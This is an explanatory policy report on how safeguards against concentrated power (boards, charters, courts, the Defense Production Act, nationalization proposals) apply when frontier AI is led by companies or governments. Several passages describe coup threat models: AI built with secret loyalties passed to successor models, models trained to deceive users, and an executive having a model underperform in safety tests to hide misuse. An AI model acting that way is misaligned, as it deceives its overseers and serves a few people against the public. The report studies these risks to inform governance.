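# Safeguards against concentrated power when frontier AI is led by governments or by companies

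## The safeguards and the kinds of control

A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains and runs the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leading projects are American companies, and governments buy from them, regulate them and sometimes fight them in court. Power concentration means that a person or small group gains control over a society, and no one else can check or reverse that control. Laws, company charters and people's willingness to refuse orders make this harder, but most of these safeguards apply to only one kind of power-holder. For example, a corporate board supervises executives, while the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains government officials. If a government takes over a frontier project from a company, shares control of it, or later hands it back, some safeguards will still apply to whoever is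 in charge and others will not.

### Why control of AI could concentrate power

Rulers and executives have always needed other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, attributes much of governments' responsiveness to this need. States depend on citizens for taxes, labour and military service, and the officials and police who carry out orders can question or refuse them. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people. The paper compares a heavily automated state to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. Because a rentier government needs little tax from its citizens, it can keep the army and the elite loyal with money and give less attention to everyone else. Companies and large government projects also depend on people. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice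 non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at 130,000 at its peak and Amazon's at 1.5 million today. Anyone directing that many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that heads of state, generals or company leaders could use sufficiently capable AI to seize power, because it could do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers without anyone having to win its consent. In the extreme case, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a single country, company or person could end up with almost all global power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He considers AI companies less dangerous than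 governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but concedes that they hold the models, the data centres and daily contact with millions of users. As an AI executive, he has an obvious interest in ranking companies lower. Power might also stay spread out. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition could keep strong models in many hands and that perhaps no developer will gain a runaway lead.

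### Ownership and control

A frontier project is company-led when private owners and managers decide what it trains, who may use the results and on what terms. It is state-directed when the company stays private but a government decides some of those matters by contract, order, licence or shareholding. It is state-owned when a government owns or runs it and appoints the people in charge. Return means that control passes from the state back to private owners. Writers also speak of soft nationalization, in which the state gradually directs more of what private firms do, and hard nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or full operating control.

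Ownership of an AI lab is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides "nationalization" into four powers: custody of the model, authority over its release, control of access, and the final say in disputes. A government can take any one of these without changing who owns the company.

Something close to this happened in June 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give officials access to future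 models before their release. Anthropic's owners didn't change, but the state directed who could use its best models during those weeks and, if the reported terms are right, to some degree afterwards. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business, on which Anthropic's models run, first alerted officials to the problem.

The state can also be formally in charge while a company has actual control. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which Washington merges all American AI development under a nine-seat council of officials and executives. The leading company takes three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, its executives steer almost every decision. The scenario is stylised, and it begins with AI that can already do AI research as well as human scientists. But a council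 that sees only what one member's systems show it is vulnerable at any level of technology.

Real projects will often mix government and company control. A company can set the terms for its consumer chatbot while a defence ministry sets the terms for the version on military networks, so it is useful to ask who controls a particular decision.

### Three groups of safeguards

Concentrated control of AI is not by itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Those means fall into three groups.

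Some safeguards are inside the company. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The charter, the company's founding document, sets the company's purpose and who votes on what. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic also has a benefit trust, which has no ordinary financial interest in the company and chooses directors to serve the company's mission. Staff can refuse a task, resign or tell outsiders. Usage records store evidence of who used a model, when, for what and with what result. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, since it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies might publicly rule out certain conduct, such as letting single individuals use large amounts of computing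 power without having to account for it. Only usage records would show whether a company had kept such a promise.

A second group consists of legal duties on the company to publish safety procedures, report serious incidents, admit outside auditors and pay for harm it causes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three state disclosure laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei now also wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block models that fail. That power would restrain companies, but it would also give officials leverage over them. Amodei recognises this problem and would limit the power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three), with protections against political favouritism.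 The third group of safeguards concerns whether officials stay within those limits.

The safeguards that bind the state include constitutional rights, courts that can order officials to stop, a legislature that controls spending and can summon witnesses, inspectors general (watchdogs who audit and investigate government agencies from inside), and public-records laws that let outsiders demand documents. Amodei's list for the United States includes the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce domestic law, and FISA, the statute on surveillance for foreign intelligence. He also points to gaps in these protections. Recording every conversation in public places would probably be constitutional, and although nobody could sort through the recordings until recently, AI now can. Agencies can also buy personal data from companies and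 analyse it in bulk. Under the American state action doctrine, most constitutional rights bind only governments, so they largely don't apply to a company-led project.

Automation affects all three groups. A company that has replaced most of its engineers with AI has few left to refuse an order, and the same is true of an army or a tax office that automates. A safeguard that depends on people can therefore weaken even if the same people stay in control.

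### Three questions to put to a safeguard

Each of these safeguards is a procedure that can fail if no one can invoke it, if those who can lack the information they need, or if no one enforces the result.

In the United States, for example, anyone can file a public-records request, but they need to know enough to describe the document, which is hard if the programme is secret. If the agency refuses, a judge has to order the release. The law also lets agencies withhold properly classified material, so the pages they release can be blacked out.

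To see what a change of control does, suppose the directors of a frontier company discover that a government agency is using the company's model to compile lists of political opponents, and they vote to stop the deployment.

If the project is company-led and the agency is an ordinary customer, the vote has a good chance of working. Directors can call for it under the company's rules. They can see the misuse if the company runs the model itself and keeps usage records. A chief executive who ignores the vote risks dismissal, and an engineer can close the account the same day. The agency may still turn to a rival company, and the board can't prevent that.

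If the project is instead state-directed and the model runs on a classified network, the board can meet and vote as before, but directors without security clearance cannot read the records and may never hear about the lists. Even if they find out, the contract may contain an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the vendor's policy. The agency may also hold its own copy of the model, in which case the board's vote would start a legal dispute while the model kept running.

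There is a serious argument for this arrangement. Fried, setting out the US Department of War's side of its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, describes a supplier that may suspend service in a crisis as an operational vulnerability. On this view, executives with such a veto hold authority that belongs to elected leaders and military commanders. The board looks wise in the case of the lists of opponents, but it would look very different if it used the same power to cut off an army in the middle of defending an ally.

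In a state-owned project, officials appoint any directors and can replace a majority that votes against them, so someone else has to stop the deployment. A court could forbid it, but only if someone with the right to sue learns about it. The legislature could withhold the money. An inspector general could investigate from inside and report the findings, probably with better access to secret files than a court or the legislature, but could not shut the model down.

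After a company returns to private ownership, its new board can vote on decisions again, but the board's power depends on what the state kept. That might be a copy of the model, a long contract, or a golden share (a small holding with special rights such as a veto). If the records from the years of state control remain secret, the new directors will not know what the model did in that time or which deployments they should stop.

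### Who leads in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, and no government owns any of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. Estimates of how far the Chinese firms trail range from about four to nine months. The research group Epoch AI calculated an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a gap of up to nine months. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run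 them, and no company or government can recall them once they are published. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January. Governments deal with the American companies in several roles at once. The US government has been a customer, running Anthropic's Claude on classified networks from July 2025, and an adversary, declaring the same company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. It also acts somewhat like a regulator, though observers disagree about how much. Fried describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 as requiring companies to show the government new models before release. The Cairo Review describes the same order as a voluntary 30-day arrangement, but adds that several AI executives reportedly believe officials expect them to take part.

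### Kinds of evidence

No government has yet taken over a frontier AI project outright and given it back, so the evidence on which safeguards would survive a takeover is indirect. The sections below take each kind of evidence separately. Theoretical arguments can show how a safeguard might fail and which assumptions the failure depends on, but not how often it would fail. Statutes, constitutions and company charters establish who is entitled to do what. They are weaker evidence of what people will do under pressure, or of how a judge will read a clause that no one has litigated. Past takeovers of banks, railways and other firms show what happened to boards, staff and records when control moved and, in some cases, moved back. However, none of those firms made a product that could replace the people overseeing it. Disputes over military AI since 2018, when Google's employees protested against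 the Pentagon's Project Maven, involve the relevant technology and parties, but there are few of them, the largest is still in court, and much of the detail is secret. China is an existing example of private AI companies under close state direction, but its courts, legislature and press differ from American ones in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference accounts for any given result.

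## Theoretical arguments about who should lead

Most writing about who should lead frontier AI concerns systems that could replace an army or a civil service. No one has deployed such systems yet, so the writers reason from incentives and institutions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar do this at length in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which describes three ways AI could help a few people take over a country.

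### Loyalty and access

The first is singular loyalty, where AI workers openly obey one person or a small group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, because AI in armies and governments will attract scrutiny. They worry about ordinary-looking decisions. In one of their scenarios, some engineers want the company's AI engineer to refuse unethical orders. Managers object that this would hurt productivity, so the system is built to refuse only illegal ones. It may then obey an instruction to build a hidden allegiance into the next model, which no law clearly forbids.

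An AI has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. A chief executive could order AI staff to build one into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models to deceive their users, although in April 2025 the report described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover.

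Exclusive access means only a few people can use the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter much more if AI were speeding up AI research. Three companies share the lead in late 2026, so nobody has exclusive access in every area.

A single centralised project would make secret loyalties harder to catch. Only the project would know the latest techniques for hiding and finding them, and the AI systems that carried out its audits might be compromised. Fewer people would have access to the best models, since a project without competitors has no commercial reason to share them. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect everything they run. Centralisation could also contribute to singular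 loyalty, though less directly, because a president with sole use of the best AI advisers could ask them how to get obedient systems into the army.

State ownership doesn't remove the risk of an ambitious executive seizing power, either. In the report's fictional Project Prometheus, the US government centralises AI development and appoints a director, who replaces the researchers with AI loyal only to him and eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots.

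### Conditions for a centralised project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would avoid a single project unless it were necessary to reduce other dangers. If a government builds one anyway, they set four conditions:

- It should centralise as little as possible, which means preferring a partnership with private firms to nationalization and letting several organisations sell access to the models.
- Several branches of government should oversee it, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries should too.
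- Formal rules should govern use of the AI and forbid using it for the political gain of a person or party.
- Authority inside the project should be divided, so that no official can decide too much alone.

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many such protections on the way to seizing power. They answer that some are hard to remove single-handedly, because a government can't rewrite the terms of service for a system it buys, and other powerful people would resist losing their say. Many potential usurpers may also act only if an easy chance comes along.

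These are reasonable answers for a company-led project. But in a state-owned one, the government owns the seller and can set the contract's terms for both sides. That leaves legislators, judges and senior officials to resist, who have to find out in time to act.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes internal safeguards for such a project in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Any technician who suspected imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, though longer halts would need more senior approval. Staff could also challenge decisions through a dissent channel modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. At the Commission, a three-person panel hears the complaint, ideally with members from outside the complainant's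 chain of command. A surrogate could speak for anyone who wanted anonymity.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid training or deployment. Before each major step, the project's teams would have to give the board a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the step is safe), and a supermajority would have to approve it. Appointments could follow the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general to audit the project and a plan for responding to an attempted coup from within, which might involve emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

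Most of these mechanisms guard against accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope and confines the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. If a president wanted the model to run a re-election campaign, the board could find that the model reliably does what users ask, but it would have no clear authority over what they ask for. The plan for countering a coup also assumes that the plotters are inside the project and that whoever commands the troops isn't one of them.

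### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had already compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They consider racing, information security and power.

Merging the American projects would remove much of the pressure on companies to neglect safety to beat each other. A single project could also keep to its own rules more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. But competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and regulation could slow the race without a merger. The effect on China is hard to predict. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the US lead, giving the project time to slow down at a dangerous moment.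 But China might pool its own resources in response, and pausing could be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China.

The arguments about information security are also mixed. Thieves would most want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware can run. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks earlier. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, or require them to do so.

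Concerns about concentrated power mostly count against a merger. A merged project would have no rival with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and everyone else would probably get worse access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because several companies would otherwise have to share the president's attention. Good design could reduce these problems. For instance, the project might do only the initial training and let many private companies adapt the models and sell access. But the project would share its models only as long as officials required it to, whereas a company in a competitive market has to offer its products to survive.

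Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but they stress how uncertain they are. The conclusion depends heavily on how one ranks the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many estimates. Someone who put it at 40 per cent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing, provided that centralisation did reduce racing.

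The number of projects is separate from who owns them. A government could own several competing laboratories, and one private company could come to dominate without a state takeover. Arguments against a single project therefore apply to nationalization only if the state merges the companies it takes over or shuts out the rest.

### The case for public control

Supporters of public control point out that companies answer to investors, while governments answer to voters. In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders feared profit-driven AI development, gave in to market incentives themselves. They propose splitting each company in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres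 like public water or power utilities. The models could then be open to inspection and free of advertisers' influence. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

Their proposal applies only if the companies fail in the financial markets. When they wrote it, both companies had recently filed to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and argues that the state should take over AI companies without paying their owners. He had explained his reasoning a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, arguing that only the state has power comparable to that of the billionaires who own AI, and that they are trying to make the state dependent on them.

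Both proposals rely on voters keeping control of a government that controls the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that tax revenue from AI companies could make a government less accountable, as oil revenue does in rentier states. Public ownership of the companies could have the same effect. It also matters which government would be in charge. A commenter on Schneier's blog thought the plan sounded logical but saw "absolutely no sign" that the current US government wanted to further the common good.

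Ackerman's method of taking over the companies would also weaken the courts just when the government most needed restraining. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry. To get around that precedent, Forever Wars suggests threatening to add sympathetic judges to the court and, if the threat fails, adding them. The plan also relies on judges' reluctance to intervene when a government invokes national security.

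Other proposals keep more than one centre of power. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) recommends publicly owned computing, data and model development alongside private companies that the state regulates like utilities. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats public, private and open-source development as competing paths that can check one another. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), Peter Dorman proposes putting AI under purpose trusts, a form of ownership that puts a public purpose ahead of profit. Different trusts could pursue different purposes, so no single government would choose them for everyone.

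### The case against public control

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He expects government control to replace competition between companies with competition for political favour. Officials would pick winners, and the winners would use their connections to keep newcomers out. This is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. Thierer's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with the problem, and Kahn decided that capture was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help consumers.

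Thierer also worries that officials with a stake in an AI company could influence what its models tell people. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The *Washington Examiner*'s "The government has no business in AI" raises a related concern about models that a government builds itself. Someone has to decide which newspapers such a model should trust, and that choice might change with each administration.

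Several of Thierer's examples don't involve state ownership, however. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated private airlines. He also describes the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatening private broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Governments can evidently pressure private companies, and companies can capture their regulators, without nationalization. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, which would give officials fewer ways to single out one company. His best argument for private control is that it preserves rivals who can offer a different model or expose abuse. With only three companies at the frontier, that protection is already weaker than his picture of thousands of entrepreneurs suggests.

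### A veto for each side

A middle position is that neither side should lead alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. For example, the company could refuse to help officials spy on their opponents, and officials could block a company's secret weapons project. They think these contracts would be relatively easy to arrange and would address a significant part of the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar division for inspections, with private auditors doing most of the work and public authorities setting and enforcing the rules.

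In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes extending shared control to other countries through a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or a single state. But a late phase of the plan merges the remaining frontier projects into the partnership, so the plan would add allied governments that can object but remove independent developers.

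A second veto adds protection only to the extent that the two sides decide independently. Suppose each side would allow a given abuse one time in ten. If their decisions are unrelated, both allow it one time in a hundred. If they always make the same decision, the abuse goes ahead one time in ten, as it would with a single veto.

The figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect companies and governments to think alike. A company wants contracts and light regulation, and a government wants the best models. David Sacks, whom the R Street Institute describes as President Trump's AI czar, has warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. Concentration in the industry makes this worse, because a government can form a much closer relationship with one company than with five.

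One side may also come to dominate the other. A government can threaten to compel the company or take its business elsewhere, and the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier should have a veto at all. A company can dominate by knowing more than the government, as in 80,000 Hours' fictional council, where officials came to depend on one member's systems. Each side can veto only what requires its help, so a veto doesn't stop executives from misusing a model inside their own company or officials from misusing a copy they already hold.

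If there are several good suppliers, a government can get round one company's refusal by buying from another. A sole supplier's refusal carries weight, but that supplier also has a hold over the government. Davidson and his co-authors want armed forces to buy from several independent developers, which deals with the risk of depending on one company. The government could still get round a refusal, however, unless the law, or enough of the suppliers, ruled out the same uses.

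### An executive and a head of state ask for the same model

Suppose a company still uses its strongest model only internally, and the chief executive asks for private, unmonitored access with no refusals, saying that monitoring slows down important work. If access requires two people's approval, with no exception for senior staff, the executive needs an accomplice. The security team might notice this use in the usage records, and the directors could dismiss the executive if they heard about it. But the security team works for the executive, the directors may know only what managers tell them, and a heavily automated company may have few people left to object.

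The executive faces stronger checks from outside. Rivals with similar models could help investigators examine the company's systems. Prosecutors can seek a search warrant, and the executive has no police force to stop officers from carrying it out. The main way around these checks is concealment, such as instructing the model to perform badly in safety tests. Concealment would be much easier for a company far ahead of everyone else.

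A president might instead ask the same company for the same private use, citing national security. The company's directors and staff don't work for the president, so they have more freedom to refuse. The contract may support them, and the company can go to court. But this request appears to carry legal authority, and a company that refuses could lose government business or be ordered to comply. Secrecy rules might keep most employees, and all of the company's rivals, from finding out. The president also oversees the federal investigators who might have pursued the executive.

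If the project is state-owned, the president asks a government-appointed official, and there is no supplier or independent company board that could refuse. The official can refuse, but the president may be able to replace them with someone who will agree. An inspector general, a legislative committee, a court or a member of staff could still intervene. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would let the project's board block an unsafe deployment, but a technically safe model could still serve one politician.

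State ownership therefore loosens the checks on a head of state, but it could tighten those on the company executive, who becomes an official answerable to inspectors, legislators and the president. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which of the two is more likely to abuse the model and how much harm each could do. The executive starts with control of the model, which the president would need someone to hand over, but only the president starts with an army.

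The president and the executive could also make a deal that gives the president private use of the model and the executive protection from prosecutors. Each would then have a reason not to veto the other's actions. Employees, rival companies, legislators and courts would be left to stop them, and would first have to learn about the deal.

### How likely is nationalization?

Predictions about nationalization rest more on argument than on measurement. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would ask whether the country needed a government-led AGI programme, and that Washington would commit fully to one. According to R Street Institute, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and reports in mid-2026 described preliminary talks between senior officials and companies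 such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. The question has arisen, but by December 2026 Washington had not taken over or merged the leading companies.

Hadshar and Davidson reject the idea that a single project is inevitable. In the appendix to their Forethought note, they consider the argument that rising costs will leave room for only one developer. If total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs, and three can do so if it is more than three times the cost. This calculation is somewhat optimistic, since competition tends to lower prices and so reduce total revenue, but it shows that high costs alone don't guarantee a monopoly. They also argue that a government worried about national security could use defence contracts and partnerships instead of a merger.

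*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), by contrast, presents government control as predictable. It argues that whenever a technology with both civilian and military uses has materially changed state power, governments have taken authority over it for national security purposes, whether it began in public or private hands. It predicts that AI will follow, with its own classified development track. This is compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's view, because a government can control military uses of AI while several private companies continue to build it.

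Two industry executives have also discussed nationalization without giving a probability. In remarks that Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reposted in March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that he didn't know whether nationalization would happen. The chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, warned that it would happen if Silicon Valley both took away white-collar jobs and let down the military.

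## Legal routes from private to state control

The US government could take control of a frontier AI project gradually. Under the "soft nationalization" that some writers described in 2024, it might begin by monitoring the companies, then restrict their customers, require approval for large training runs and put officials on their boards. Full ownership would come last, if at all, because it would be expensive and disruptive, and because officials mostly want control over uses that affect security.

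The government has since begun reviewing new models before their release and has restricted one company's customers. It has not taken other steps on the 2024 list, such as requiring licences for training runs. The table lists the main legal routes, from mildest to strongest.

| Step | Who decides | What Congress must do | What control passes | The company's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase terms | The agency that buys | Fund the purchase | That agency's own use of the model | Stays |
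| Review before release | The president and security officials | Nothing, while review is voluntary | Early access and some influence over timing | Stays |
| Defense Production Act | The president or delegated officials | Keep the Act in force | Priority over other customers, and perhaps more | Stays, but must obey valid orders |
| Shares and golden shares | The administration and the company, by agreement | Supply money, or pass a law if the stake is compulsory | Votes, vetoes or a board seat, depending on the terms | Stays, perhaps with a government director |
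| Conservatorship | An official named in a new law | Pass that law | The powers of directors and shareholders | Loses its powers |
| Purchase or seizure | The president, under a law | Authorise it and pay for it | Ownership | Serves only if the government wants it |

### Purchase terms

An agency can write conditions into a contract without any new law. The any-lawful-use term, for example, affects only what the agency itself may do with the model, but other terms affect the model's behaviour. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to charge vendors the cost of removing a model that broke them. A company that trains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone to keep the government's business.

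The board can protect itself by refusing to sell. The consequences of refusing became more serious in February 2026, when the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over contract terms.

### Review before release

Trump declined to sign an early version of the executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026. PBS quotes him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a softer version on 2 June. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order largely as a cybersecurity measure. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the period of access requested from companies before publication fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the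 final order.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, with protections for trade secrets and security. All of this is voluntary. A company that skips the review breaks no law, and its board can still vote to release the model, so the Cairo Review's description of the order is more accurate than Fried's.

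In practice, companies face considerable pressure to take part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was publicly urging Meta to join after OpenAI, Google and others had submitted models. The administration completed the detailed rules in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published them as of a September report (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read the rules, or whether a company that takes part can still share its models with foreign governments.

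A real licensing system might restrain officials better than the voluntary arrangement does. An agency that refuses a licence under a statute normally has to give reasons, and the company can ask a court to review them. Under the voluntary arrangement, an official who wants to delay a model can suggest that the company wait, which leaves nothing to appeal. The company also knows that the government has compulsory powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the government might not need a new law to impose a restriction like that.

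### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest relevant statute. Congress let four of its original seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of these, Title II, allowed the government to requisition property. The other three covered prices and wages, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans. Titles I, III and VII remain, and none gives the president a general power to take over a company.

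Title I covers priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government contract and fulfil it ahead of other work. An AI company might therefore have to give the military computing time it had promised to commercial customers. The president could also use the allocation power to direct scarce chips or data-centre capacity to a chosen project, which would favour one developer without merging any companies. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War.

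The legal test gives the president wide discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president may use Title I when he or she "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defence. It also describes a second requirement, that the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. In the Act itself, this finding applies to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order for the military's own use of a model may not need it.

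Title III authorises loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In April 2026 Trump used it to support natural gas infrastructure. The government might also use it to pay for an AI company's data centre in return for guaranteed access. Congress has more control here, because the administration must notify it of loans and guarantees totalling more than $50 million, and direct purchases and subsidies above that amount need an act of Congress. The president can waive some of these requirements in an emergency.

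Title VII lets the government demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used this power to order AI developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the government that might otherwise break competition law. A president could use such an agreement to bring rival laboratories into a joint programme while leaving their owners and boards in place.

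Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties now use the Act as a general tool to subsidise favoured industries, helped by an ever wider definition of national defence. Recent administrations' use of the Act for vaccines, clean energy, minerals and gas partly supports his claim.

Most of the Act now expires on 11 December 2026. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Another short lapse would not be unusual, since the Act lapsed for some weeks in late 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to old contracts during a lapse. They can arguably keep placing priority orders under framework contracts that already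 carry a rating, so a lapse would protect a company with such a contract less than one without.

Four provisions of the Defense Production Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the provision on voluntary agreements and the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

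Congress is also considering a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April. It would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declares national emergencies, so this limit would mainly add a public step rather than a second decision-maker. The bill would also drop the requirement for an act of Congress before large Title III purchases and subsidies. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit controls on a material's distribution in the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress.

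### Can the Act compel a different model?

It is much less clear whether Title I could force a company to change its product, and no court has decided the question. It became a practical one in February 2026, when the Department of War threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

The government might want to use the existing model under a contract that omits the company's usage policy, to have the company switch off filters that block certain requests, or to have the company retrain the model to stop refusing.

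The government's best argument is that the Act is broad. Title I covers materials, services and facilities, and the definition of materials includes technical information. A president could say that the military is ordering a model the company already sells, and that a supplier can't avoid a compulsory order by attaching a list of forbidden uses, because then any company could exempt itself from the Act in the same way.

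The company's best argument comes from the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders. They let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, or when the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model without safeguards is an item it doesn't supply. The rules also have an exception for things a supplier makes only for its own use, which might cover a model the company has never released.

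The company's position is stronger when the government requests a larger change. Removing a contract clause leaves the product as it was, but retraining requires skilled staff to do new work and create a model the company has chosen not to make. The company could also object to retraining on free-speech grounds. The government could reply that factories routinely adapt goods to military specifications. A judge might well accept that argument for a software setting but not for new training.

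Wilfully breaking a Title I order carries a penalty of up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a company of this size, but the prison term would matter more to the executive who had to sign the refusal. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, and the company would risk contempt if it still refused.

### Shares and golden shares

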